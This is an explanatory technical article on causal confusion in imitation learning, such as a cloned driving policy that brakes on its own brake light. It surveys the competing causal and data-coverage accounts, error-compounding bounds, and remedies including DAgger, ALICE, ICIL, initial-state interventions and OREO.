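# Remedies for causal confusion in imitation and offline learning

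## What is causal confusion, and why can more information make an imitator worse?

Causal confusion is a failure of machine-learning systems that learn a task by copying an expert. The system learns to predict the expert's actions from something in the recordings that accompanies those actions but doesn't cause them. Its predictions are accurate, but it performs badly once it acts for itself. The standard account is *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which also calls the failure causal misidentification. Its example is a car that brakes because its own brake light is on. Oddly, causal confusion can make a learner that sees more of what the expert saw drive worse than one that sees less.

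### Learning from an expert

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. A policy is a rule that takes the current situation and gives an action, or a probability for each possible action. The proficient agents are together called the expert. The expert can be a person, though it is often a program that does the job well but too slowly for everyday use. A demonstration is a record of the situations the expert met and the action it chose in each. It doesn't include the expert's reasons, so if a driver turns right at a crossroads, the learner gets only "turn right".

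Behavioral cloning is the simplest way to use such records. It treats every recorded moment as an exam question, with the observation as the question and the expert's action as the answer, and adjusts a neural network until its answers match. For a policy π that gives probabilities, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) states the objective as minimising the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, that is, the average of −log π(a | x) over all recorded pairs of observation x and action a. The penalty is small where the network gave a high probability to what the expert did. Cloning is an offline method: it works from a fixed set of recordings, and the learner neither acts nor asks anything until training is over. (Offline learning is the wider term, and also covers records that include rewards.)

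Cloning has a long-known weakness. The policy trains on situations the expert encountered, but its own small errors lead it into others. For example, a robot that grips a cup slightly off centre soon sees the cup at an angle that appears in no demonstration. Researchers call this difference between the training situations and the learner's own covariate shift. Yet cloning dates back to 1964 and has often worked in practice, so de Haan and colleagues asked whether the shift was still a problem. They concluded that it is especially harmful when the policy relies on the wrong features.

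### The brake light

Suppose we train two networks of the same design to drive by behavioral cloning. Network A receives a camera image that shows the windscreen and the dashboard. Network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training error, but only B drives well on the road. The dashboard has an indicator that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, and A brakes only when the indicator is on, so it uses an effect of braking as a cue to brake.

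This is a thought experiment, but some invented numbers show why training would produce a policy that follows the brake light. Suppose the driver brakes in 10% of video frames, and in long stretches, so that 95% of frames with the brake on are followed by another. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking a moment earlier. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on and never otherwise then agrees with the driver in 99% of frames, and is wrong only when braking begins or ends. A policy that looks for pedestrians, who are small and hard to pick out, might agree in only 97%. Cloning selects for agreement with the driver, so it favours the policy that follows the light. On the road, that policy starts with the light off, so it does not brake and the light stays off. It therefore never brakes, despite its 99% accuracy on the video.

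Masking the dashboard removes the shortcut, so the network has to rely on the pedestrians. The extra information makes the imitator worse by providing that shortcut. Training did not malfunction when the network learned to use it. As Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) remark of such associations generally in *Causal Machine Learning*, it would be wasteful for a model to ignore them unless forced to.

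Researchers have seen the same thing in trained systems. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports a cloned policy for the Atari game Pong that predicted the expert's moves from the score on the screen, which is no use for hitting the ball. In a staged task in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top of it. In the demonstrations, a white background went with the horizontal pull. The cloned policy succeeded in 44% of trials, because against a white background it often pulled horizontally when another book was on top, and that book fell. The researchers traced the failures to the demonstrations that paired a white background with a horizontal pull. Success rose to 84% after they rebalanced the data, which is good evidence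 that the background caused the failures.

### Seeing a feature and setting it

De Haan and colleagues describe imitation with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. The graph has a separate variable for each feature of the observation at time t, such as the pedestrian, the brake light or the car's speed. The previous observation and the previous action have arrows to every current feature, since the world depends on its state a moment ago and on what the expert did. Only some of the current features have arrows to the expert's current action. The learner sees all the features but does not know which ones influence that action.

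A cause here is a feature with an arrow to the expert's action. A nuisance correlate is a feature that has no such arrow but still predicts the action in the demonstrations, because of a confounder, a variable that influences both and so makes them correlated. In the driving example, the confounder is the previous moment. A pedestrian stepped into the road, so the driver braked, and the brake light is now on. The pedestrian is still in the road, so the driver keeps braking. The light predicts the braking because both result from what happened a moment earlier, but neither the light nor the dashboard affects the driver's decision.

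Kaddour and colleagues point out that the expert and the learner see the same things in this set-up. The problem is different when there is a hidden confounder, which is missing from the learner's data. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) gives the example of a coach who works from match records and knows where a player stood but not whether the player was healthy enough to shoot.

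The notation do(x) represents an intervention that sets a variable to x from outside, as opposed to an observation that the variable equals x. The intervention removes all the arrows into that variable and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Kaddour and colleagues use the example of an espresso machine with a built-in barometer. You can learn the boiler pressure by reading the barometer, but breaking the barometer so that it shows zero doesn't change the pressure. So p(pressure | reading) differs from p(pressure | do(reading)), which equals p(pressure) for any value the reading is set to.

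Like the barometer, the brake light is a correlate and not a cause. With the invented numbers above, p(brake | light on) is 0.95. If a mechanic wires the light to come on at random, p(brake | do(light on)) is 0.10, the driver's ordinary rate of braking. If someone instead puts a dummy in the road, the driver brakes. The expert's action changes when we intervene on a cause, but not when we intervene on a nuisance correlate.

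Cloning learns p(action | features), but driving requires p(action | do(features)). When the learner takes over, its own past actions switch the light on and off, so the light's old relationship to what the expert would do no longer holds. De Haan and colleagues model any such shift as an intervention on the observation, so a policy that gets p(action | do(features)) right is robust to it. They also prove a converse, that a learner matching the expert's response under every intervention must have the correct causal graph, provided that the graph accounts for every statistical independence in the data (an assumption called faithfulness). *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that recorded frequencies alone are not enough to determine how the expert would act if someone set the state.

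### Why held-out demonstrations miss it

Testing on held-out data, the usual safeguard in machine learning, detects a network that has memorised its training examples. It can't detect this fault, because the held-out demonstrations come from the same expert, whose braking turned the light on in those frames too. The brake-light policy would score 99% on a million new frames from that expert. A larger test set only measures p(action | features) more precisely, and the fault doesn't come from a poor estimate of that quantity.

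To show this in practice, de Haan and colleagues took five standard control tasks and added the previous action to each as a nuisance correlate. In the simplest, MountainCar, a car in a valley has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill, according to the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* documentation. At each time step, the driver sees the car's position and velocity, chooses to push left, push right or do nothing, and loses one point. The engine changes the velocity by 0.001 per step, while gravity on the slope can change it by up to 0.0025. The car therefore can't drive straight up and has to rock back and forth, reversing its push at the right moments.

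The second task was Hopper, which the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page describes as a two-dimensional one-legged figure that hops forward by applying torques at three hinges. The other three were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where the policy sees two consecutive frames of the screen. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error for reward.

Each task had two versions, with the same demonstrations and network design. In the "confounded" version, the observation also included the previous action, either as an extra number at a position unknown to the learner or, in the Atari games, as a small symbol drawn on the screen. In the "original" version, random noise replaced the number, and the Atari screens stayed unchanged. In the MountainCar code that de Haan and colleagues released, the extra number is the expert's last action during training but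 the learner's own last action during testing. A policy that simply repeats the number will therefore keep doing whatever it did first, and it will fail because the task depends on reversing at the right time.

Taken alone, the planted number carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's action in MountainCar, which was more than one of the two real causes (0.377 bits) and nearly as much as the other (0.707 bits).

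All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations in both versions, but their rewards differed. In the original version, reward approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. In the confounded version, the policy either needed many more demonstrations to reach a similar reward or failed completely. The clearest case was Pong, where the confounded policy had lower held-out error but earned less reward in play, so choosing between the two policies by held-out error, the usual test, would have selected the worse one.

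*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) later gave the name "copycat problem" to this special case, in which the previous action is the nuisance correlate.

### Driving with and without a memory

De Haan and colleagues recognized that a digit in the corner of a Pong screen is an artificial cue, so they cited an example that nobody had planted. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained a policy to imitate a driver in the photorealistic video game Grand Theft Auto V. The expert was the game's own navigation system, and the dataset contained 2.5 million frames. The policy saw the view through the windscreen and an overhead plan of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In some versions, the plan also showed the path the car had just taken.

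Wang and colleagues tested each policy on held-out recordings and then let it drive ten times at each of eight new locations. If the car got stuck for 30 seconds, the game's driver took over, which counted as an intervention. Their "perplexity" is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, so lower is better and values can be below 1. Distance is the average number of metres between interventions.

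| Overhead plan | Own past path shown | Perplexity | Distance | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned to direction of travel | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Turned to direction of travel | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| North always up | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |
| North always up | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |

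De Haan and colleagues reproduce the first two rows. When the policy was given its history, it predicted the expert better, but it drove little more than half as far between interventions and needed more than twice as many. The spreads are wide, especially for collision counts, but the north-up plan shows the same pattern. The pattern appeared even though Wang and colleagues had disturbed the expert's steering every 30 seconds, which gave the data some examples of recovery from errors. Adding a road map to the plan also shortened the distances, but it made the predictions slightly worse, so the map does not show the combination of better prediction and worse driving that suggests causal confusion.

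The results in the table don't establish the reason, because they fit two explanations. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to cloning's tendency to overfit to the expert's data distribution. De Haan and colleagues attribute it to causal confusion. In their account, a sequence of past positions reveals past speed and steering, which predict the next action but don't cause it.

In later systems, too, better prediction has come with worse performance. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, trained a simulated robot to type a seven-digit password on buttons that changed places in every trial, so it had to remember how far it had got. They then added a training signal that taught the network to report how many buttons it had pressed, which the task requires it to know. Accuracy rose on unseen expert recordings. On the robot's own attempts, however, the accuracy of the count fell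 from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute this to a lack of recordings that resemble the robot's own attempts. *Lao Siji* (2026), an adaptation of the driver-assistance software openpilot, found that longer offline imitation gave the lowest error against recorded human driving of any variant in its family, but also added the most at-fault failures.

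Across systems, error against a recording is a poor predictor of how well a system drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven driving systems and found no significant relation between their distance from the recorded path and their driving score in simulation (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). It also cites an earlier result in which a small network, given only the car's own speed and acceleration and no information about the road, matched the best systems of its day on a standard set of recordings. Newer scores that check the planned path for collisions and progress predict simulated driving much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over eight systems.

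A gap between the two kinds of test does not prove causal confusion, though. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists other sources, including that recorded tests penalize a good manoeuvre if the human chose a different one. A more specific sign is that an added input improves prediction but worsens performance, as in the Pong and Grand Theft Auto results.

### The kinds of remedy

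Some proposed remedies look for the features the expert responds to, either in the recordings alone or by intervention, which means running candidate policies and then asking the expert about the resulting situations or measuring the reward. Another approach has the expert label the situations the learner gets into. In its best-known form, DAgger (dataset aggregation), the learner acts, the expert labels the states it reached, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. Researchers have also developed statistical adjustments, and tests of whether imitation is possible at all, for cases where the expert saw something the learner can't see or where hidden noise affected the recorded actions. Other methods aim to stop policies with a memory from repeating their past actions.

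## Is the failure a causal mistake or a lack of data where the learner goes?

Researchers disagree about what goes wrong when a policy follows the brake light. De Haan and colleagues argue that the policy has misidentified the causes of the expert's actions, so the remedy is to find the right ones. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that the policy has learned too little about the situations its own actions lead to. They propose supplying data about those situations, or giving more weight to the little data there is. The two accounts are mathematically compatible, but they differ on what happens when the data or the network falls short of the ideal.

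### What the causal side proves

De Haan and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that if the expert's and the learner's causal models are both faithful and give the same p(action | do(features = x)) for every action and every x, then the two models have identical graphs.

Intervening on all the features cuts them off from the previous state and action, so any remaining dependence between a feature and the action must come from an arrow between them. Faithfulness guarantees that every such arrow leaves a dependence. Models that give the same answers therefore have the same arrows.

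The proposition applies to a learner that already answers every do(x) query correctly. It does not show whether a learner could get those answers from recordings alone.

### The objection that nothing is hidden

De Haan and colleagues call the previous state and action a confounder. Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner can see this confounder in the recorded data. On the textbook definition they use, features and action are confounded only if p(action | features) differs from p(action | do(features)). *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* supports them by proving that, in general, once the values of a variable's direct causes are known, observing the variable at some value and setting it to that value give the same probabilities for everything else.

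The brake light example is consistent with this, because its figures, p(brake | light on) = 0.95 and p(brake | do(light on)) = 0.10, are for the light alone, while a policy's input includes both the light and the road. Suppose the driver brakes exactly when a pedestrian is in the road. Then p(brake | pedestrian, light off) is 1, whether the light is off during normal driving or because a mechanic disconnected it. With the invented numbers from before, the driver starts braking in 0.5% of frames, so a million frames include 5,000 that show a pedestrian with the light still off. If a network could detect every pedestrian, a policy that brakes for pedestrians would match the driver in 100% of frames, compared with 99% for the policy that follows the light, so cloning would select the pedestrian policy.

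Spencer and colleagues therefore hold that cloning is consistent, meaning that it converges on the expert's policy, given unlimited data, demonstrations that cover every situation, and a policy class (the set of policies the network can represent) that includes the expert's. The resulting policy gives the right action under every intervention do(x), so under faithfulness it also has the right graph, and the two results are compatible.

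In their view, the remaining causes are a shortage of data and misspecification, where the policy class doesn't include the expert's policy. A network that can't detect pedestrians reliably has to make some errors, and cloning puts those errors in situations that are rare in the recordings. The learner's actions then feed back into its later inputs, and the rare situations become common.

### How a small error grows

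*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives two bounds that show how much it matters where the errors occur. Let a task last T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let ε be the average probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's.

Held-out demonstrations measure the learner's error rate on the expert's states, ε. If the learner and a deterministic expert run side by side from the same start, they stay in the same states until they first disagree, and the chance that they disagree within T steps is at most Tε. After that, the learner may be in any state and could incur the maximum task loss, 1, at every step. The expected extra loss is therefore at most Tε × T, or T²ε.

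Now suppose ε is the error rate on the learner's own states. We start with a run in which the expert takes every action, then hand over one step at a time, so the learner takes the first action, then the first two, and so on. Each handover changes a single action, in a state that the learner reached, and the expert finishes the run. The change adds no cost if the learner and expert agree on that action, and at most u if they disagree, where u is the largest extra cost that one deviation can cause when the expert acts from then on. After T handovers the learner takes every action, and the expected extra cost is at most uTε.

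For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the quadratic bound is 100, which is the highest cost a run can have, so it guarantees nothing. The linear bound equals u. If the cost counts disagreements, u is 1. If the expert needs five costly steps to recover from a mistake, u is about 5. If the mistake takes the car off a bridge, u can approach T, and the linear bound is then no better than the quadratic one.

Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which quadratic growth does occur. A learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, training on correct previous items but receiving its own outputs at test time. At the same T and ε, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes, compared with 1 if mistakes didn't affect later predictions.

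(Spencer and colleagues print the condition for the quadratic bound as an error rate on the learner's states. The inequality still holds, because u can't exceed T, but it then no longer describes cloning, which controls the error only on the expert's states. The version in Ross and colleagues is the right one.)

### Three regimes, and a remedy without queries

Between these bounds, Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes using the density ratio, which is how many times more often the learner visits a state than the expert did. If this ratio never exceeds C, the error rate on the learner's states is at most Cε, and substituting this into the linear bound gives TCuε.

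| Regime | Policy class includes the expert's policy? | Density ratio | Extra cost of cloning | Prescription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Any | Falls towards zero with data | Collect more demonstrations |
| Goldilocks | No | At most C | At most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε | Reweight the demonstrations |
| Hard | No | Unbounded | Up to order T²ε | Query the expert repeatedly |

The policy that follows the brake light never brakes, so its light is always off. If pedestrians turn up as often as before, 10% of its frames have a pedestrian present and the light off, 20 times the 0.5% in the recordings. Its error rate rises from 1% to 10%.

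ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), the method proposed for the Goldilocks regime, needs a simulator but doesn't need to query the expert again. It runs the current policy in the simulator to find which states that policy reaches, and estimates the density ratio for each recorded state. It then retrains on the original demonstrations, multiplying the loss at each state by that state's ratio. Since the new policy reaches new states, ALICE repeats the process and pools the losses from all rounds.

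In the brake-light example, the frames with a pedestrian and no light would each count 20 times. The light-following policy would then have a weighted error of 10%. The policy that looks for pedestrians would stay at 3%, if it misses them equally often with the light on or off. Training would then favor the right policy, even though nobody had identified the light as a nuisance correlate.

Reweighting guarantees an extra cost of at most Tu(ε + γ), where ε is now the weighted error and γ is the error in the estimated ratios. The ratios are hard to estimate, so in practice Spencer and colleagues often damp them by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. Another version compares the states that follow the learner's and the expert's actions, rather than the actions themselves. It doesn't need a bounded ratio, but the learner must be able to recover from any mistake in one step. Reweighting can't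 help in a situation the expert never visited, because there is no recorded frame to weight.

Spencer and colleagues didn't test any of this in their experiments. They compared plain cloning with the expert on standard control tasks, using 25 expert runs and seven random seeds, and reported no scores for ALICE. Cloning matched the expert's score of 500 on CartPole and scored 3,258 ± 396 on Hopper, against the expert's 3,554 ± 216, which left little to improve. They concluded that the benchmarks are in the easy regime.

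One comparison bears on the diagnosis. They added the previous action to the input, much as de Haan and colleagues had. On MountainCar the cloned policy scored −105.4 ± 16.6 with the previous action and −107.8 ± 16.4 without it, so adding it did not hurt performance. On the simulated walker Walker2d the average fell from 5,349 to 4,451, though with a spread of nearly 1,500. They give no such score for Hopper. They also repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found cloning weak, and they say that stronger optimisation and different networks produced reasonable results.

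### When errors compound: newer results

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning can avoid a quadratic shortfall in reward when the policy class includes the expert's policy. For a deterministic expert and a learner that uses the same policy at every step, minimising the negative log-likelihood gives a shortfall of order R log|Π|/n, where R is the range of the total reward, |Π| is the number of policies in the class and n is the number of recorded runs. With up to one unit of reward per step, R equals the number of steps, T, so the shortfall grows linearly with T. The older analysis bounds the error at each step and assumes the worst after a mistake, whereas this one bounds the chance that the learner departs from the expert at any point in a run. The paper also proved that querying the expert can't improve on this rate without further assumptions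 about the policy class.

The result assumes that the learner can represent the expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when it can't, a learner could in principle still avoid amplifying its errors over the length of the task, but no computationally efficient algorithm can do much better than amplifying them in proportion to that length.

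Robots raise a different problem because their actions are continuous. The bounds above count an action as right or wrong, and a predicted steering angle almost never equals the expert's exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a learner can bring its average distance from the expert's actions close to zero and still be "wrong" every time. The small distances can also compound exponentially, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and disturbances die out by themselves. In tasks they constructed with these properties, any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone can have an execution error of order 1.05^T times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling. For T = 100, that factor is about 130. If disturbances don't die out by themselves, the factor is 2^T for any kind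 of policy.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. In each system, the expert corrects deviations in a way that would amplify them in the other, but it never deviates in the direction that would distinguish the two. A learner that copies the demonstrations therefore has no data on how to correct deviations in that direction, and whatever response it chooses, small errors grow in at least one of the systems.

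This favours Spencer and colleagues, since the construction contains no nuisance correlate. In the accompanying simulations, the policy did worse in its own runs as training went on, even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell, so that symptom can appear without causal confusion. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are spread widely enough.

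*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) offers two remedies that don't require repeatedly querying the expert. Where disturbances die out by themselves, the policy can use action chunking, which means predicting a short sequence of actions and carrying it out without using new observations. Elsewhere, adding noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations gives the learner examples of how the expert recovers.

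In practice, chunking may work for another reason. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested policies that choose a new action at every step but see only an observation from several steps ago. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, ordinary one-step policies succeeded in 68.9% of trials, chunked policies in 89.2% and delayed policies in 94.0%. They explain that an older observation looks more like the demonstrations because it dates from before the latest errors built up. Delay didn't recover the whole benefit on every task, though. When the task was hanging up a tool, one-step policies succeeded in 28.0% of trials, chunked policies in 75.2% and delayed policies in 51.6%.

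### What evidence would separate the two accounts

Both sides agree that cloning can fail when a confounder is truly hidden. Suppose a siren makes the driver and the surrounding cars pull over, but the recording has no sound. The learner sees the driver pull over when other cars do, so it may pull over whenever other cars park. More video of the same kind won't correct this, because no frame shows whether there was a siren. Spencer and colleagues concede that cloning fails in such cases even with infinite data.

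Their account predicts that, when nothing is hidden, the harm from an added nuisance correlate will disappear with enough data and a good enough network. The evidence is mixed. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, some confounded policies caught up after many more demonstrations and others never did. The later MountainCar result fits the prediction, and so does an appendix experiment in which de Haan and colleagues used generative adversarial imitation learning. This method lets the policy act and trains it until its runs resemble the expert's. Its learning curves with and without the previous action as an input did not differ significantly, so practice in the situations the policy itself reached was apparently enough, without any search for causes.

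A clearer experiment would change one factor at a time. Researchers could add expert demonstrations from the unfamiliar road positions the learner drifts into, while keeping the brake light matched to the expert's braking. If the policy still failed, unfamiliar positions could not be the whole explanation. In a second test, researchers could keep the positions the same and switch the light at random in the recordings. The book-pulling robot, which improved after researchers rebalanced the backgrounds in its data, comes close to this second test and supports the causal account. But rebalancing is also a form of reweighting, so the result could also support Spencer and colleagues' account.

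## Can the expert's reasons be found without asking further questions?

If a statistical test on the recordings could identify the features the driver responds to, engineers could mask everything else and clone as before. De Haan and colleagues tried causal discovery, the search for causes in such data, on MountainCar, but its usual rule implied that none of the features was a cause. Later researchers have had more success, mostly by adding information to the recordings, such as data from a second environment or a signal from the demonstrator about what matters.

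### Testing the recordings

Causal discovery relies on conditional independence. Two variables are independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one doesn't help you predict the other. In video frames where the driver was already braking a moment earlier, the brake light is always on, so it can't help predict when the driver lets go of the brake. Whether the pedestrian is still in the road does help. Given the past, then, the driver's action is independent of the light but not of the pedestrian.

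The PC algorithm, probably the most widely used method of causal discovery, runs many tests of this kind and keeps the causal graphs that match the results. It assumes faithfulness, meaning that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. In the graph that de Haan and colleagues use for imitation, the algorithm draws an arrow from a feature to the expert's action if and only if the feature gives information about the action beyond what the previous observation and action give. They measured this as mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another.

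The rule works for the brake light because pedestrians step out unpredictably. In MountainCar, the previous position, velocity and push exactly determine the car's current position and velocity, so observing the current values adds no information once the previous ones are known.

| MountainCar feature | Information about the action (bits) | Information given the past (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First real cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
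| Second real cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (nuisance correlate) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

In theory, all the values in the last column are zero, so the nonzero estimates are probably estimation error. The nuisance correlate has the largest one. Someone who applied the rule would conclude that the expert ignores position and velocity, the only things it responds to. More demonstrations would just bring the estimates closer to zero.

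Faithfulness fails here because the independence comes from exact physics, not from a missing arrow in the causal graph. De Haan and colleagues point out that ordinary tasks have the same problem, since a robot's goal, for example, usually stays fixed for a whole run. A delivery robot's destination may be the main reason for every turn it makes, but its current value adds no information once the past is known, because the past already includes it.

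They also tried a softer method that estimates how probable each set of causes is from how well it predicts the demonstrations, favoring small sets. When they then tried out candidate policies, this gave them a head start on MountainCar but little or no advantage on Hopper.

### Comparing several environments

Suppose doctors in two hospitals use the same criteria to decide who goes on a ventilator, but the patients who need one have some irrelevant second illness more often in one hospital than in the other. Of the illness and the criteria, only the criteria are linked to ventilation in the same way in both hospitals, so a learner that relied only on them should do well in a third. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) bases its method, ICIL, on this idea.

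ICIL splits each observation into a part that all environments share and a part specific to each environment, and gives the policy only the shared part. It trains a classifier to predict the environment from the shared part, and trains the network that extracts this part to make the classifier fail. The two parts together must predict the next observation, which prevents the split from discarding too much information, and a further penalty keeps them statistically independent. The policy then learns by ordinary cloning, with an extra penalty on actions that would lead to observations unlike the expert's.

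Bica and colleagues tested the ventilator case on intensive-care records, with 2,000 patients in each of three environments. They added a variable that matched the doctors' decision 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other and 80% in the test environment. Because the decision is yes or no, a policy that did the opposite of the added variable would be right 90% and 80% of the time in training, but only 20% of the time in the test. ICIL matched the doctors' decisions in 85.5% of test cases, compared with 78.3% for cloning and 79.4% for the best other method. The researchers could not let these policies treat patients, so the test measures only agreement with recorded decisions. On four control tasks, where the policies did act, ICIL consistently beat the alternatives with 1 to 20 demonstrations per environment.

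The method makes the strong assumptions that the environments differ in their nuisance correlates but agree in everything the expert uses, and that there is no hidden confounder. A brake light comes on when the driver brakes in every city, so in recordings from ten cities it would look as stable a guide to braking as the pedestrian. Telling the two apart would require recordings from a car with a disconnected brake light. Real causes can also vary between environments. If one city has more pedestrians, then pedestrians help the classifier identify the city, and training pushes the network to discard information about them. Bica and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the causes have the same distribution in every environment.

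### Randomising the starting state

The first moment of a run has no earlier events that could act as confounders. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use this fact by choosing the starting state at random, having the expert perform the task from there, and repeating the process many times. The expert doesn't have to answer any questions, but someone has to be able to set and record the system's state, which is easiest in a simulator.

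For each observed feature, their algorithm looks for a state variable whose starting value is statistically dependent on both the feature at the first step and at least one of the expert's actions over the next few steps. If it finds none, it masks the feature. In a task where a cart has to balance a pole, the pole's starting angle affects both how the pole looks and how the expert pushes the cart, so the algorithm keeps the feature that shows the pole. An indicator that displays the previous action has no action to display at the first step, so it is unrelated to the randomly drawn starting state and the algorithm masks it.

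The random draw is an intervention on the starting state. Without it, whatever sets up each run could influence both the state and the indicator, making them look related. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that with enough runs the intervention never causes the algorithm to lose a correct mask, and that in some systems the algorithm finds the right mask only with the intervention.

They call their masking "conservative", meaning that it never masks a feature that influences the expert. It can still keep a feature that the expert never uses, such as the pole's shadow, which passes both tests because it moves with the pole. This error is safer than masking a cause, because a policy can still learn with a leftover correlate but can't respond to a cause it doesn't receive.

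The guarantee holds for an unlimited number of runs and assumes that the causal graph is faithful and the same at every time step. It also assumes that the expert uses only features that reflect the underlying state and reacts to them within a fixed number of steps. A technical condition requires smooth probability distributions, which, taken literally, rules out environments where the current state exactly determines the next one. The proof therefore doesn't cover deterministic environments, though determinism doesn't invalidate the tests themselves, because they don't involve the past.

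Pfrommer and colleagues tested the algorithm on CartPole, a balancing task, and Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a dot. To display the previous action, they added a coloured square to the CartPole images and a moving red dot to the Reacher images. A separate network compressed each image into a few numbers meant to be disentangled, with each describing a different aspect of the scene. In CartPole, the algorithm masked only the one of the three numbers that described the square. The masked policy did much better than plain cloning in both tasks. In CartPole it came close to a policy trained on images with the square's corner painted over by hand, but in Reacher a gap remained, which they attributed to imperfect disentanglement. When one number mixes a cause with a correlate, the algorithm can only keep both or mask both.

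### Hiding objects during training

OREO, the method in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, hides random objects during training so that the policy can't depend too heavily on any one of them. It doesn't try to identify which features are causes. A network first learns to assign each image patch one of 512 codes, and similar-looking objects, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes. During cloning, OREO switches off each code with probability one half, which blanks every patch with that code. Ordinary dropout blanks the network's units individually, so it would often leave a digit legible.

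OREO hides the brake light in half of the training examples, so the network has to learn to use pedestrians as a cue. But OREO hides pedestrians just as often, and then the light is the best remaining cue, so the network learns to use that as well. On the road neither is hidden, and the network uses both. Pfrommer and colleagues similarly criticize OREO for weakening the policy's attention to a nuisance correlate without removing it. OREO also assumes that the correlate doesn't share a code with any cause. If it does, OREO hides the two together, and the network never trains on examples where only the correlate is hidden.

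The tests used 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0% and a human player 100%.

| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 73.2% | 44.1% |
| Ordinary dropout | 79.0% | 47.4% |
| DropBlock (blanks neighbouring units together) | 91.7% | 49.8% |
| Random masks without a search for the best one | 71.7% | 36.2% |
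| OREO | 105.6% | 51.2% |

OREO beat plain cloning in all but two games, Asterix and Breakout. Its lead in the median is small, though, so a few games account for much of its lead in the mean. The random masks are the first stage of de Haan and colleagues' remedy, and they did not help without the second stage, a search that uses expert queries or rewards.

To show that their cloned Pong policy relied on the score, the same researchers covered the score, and the policy played badly. A policy trained with the score covered played well whether or not the score was visible.

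### Choosing a mask inside a robot policy

In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a common robot policy, on recordings while random masks hid parts of its image features. The robot then performed the task under different masks, and a simple model estimated from the rewards which features to keep. Choosing the mask therefore requires trial runs as well as recordings.

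Chen and colleagues' main theoretical claim is that the features need not be disentangled. They prove that the function from the true causes to the action is well defined even if the features influence one another. The proof doesn't show that a search will find the true causes. The image network produces 153,600 numbers, so there are 2^153,600 possible masks, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge are too many to search exhaustively.

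In the simulated task, one robot arm picks up a red cube and passes it to the other arm. All the demonstrations included six other cubes, and the test removed them. Plain ACT's success rate fell from 89% with the extra cubes to 23% without them, while the version with a chosen mask fell from 96% to 82%. A random mask gave 48% in the test, so training under masks seems to account for some of the gain and the choice of mask for the rest. Plain ACT did better than the chosen mask, at 91%, when its demonstrations varied the extra cubes and often included only a few, compared with 34% when every demonstration had six.

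It is doubtful whether this was causal confusion. The six cubes' colours and positions never changed, so they couldn't predict the expert's actions by themselves. ACT may have used the cubes as landmarks for finding the red one, or it may have failed because its training data included no empty table, which would be ordinary covariate shift.

### Where the expert looks

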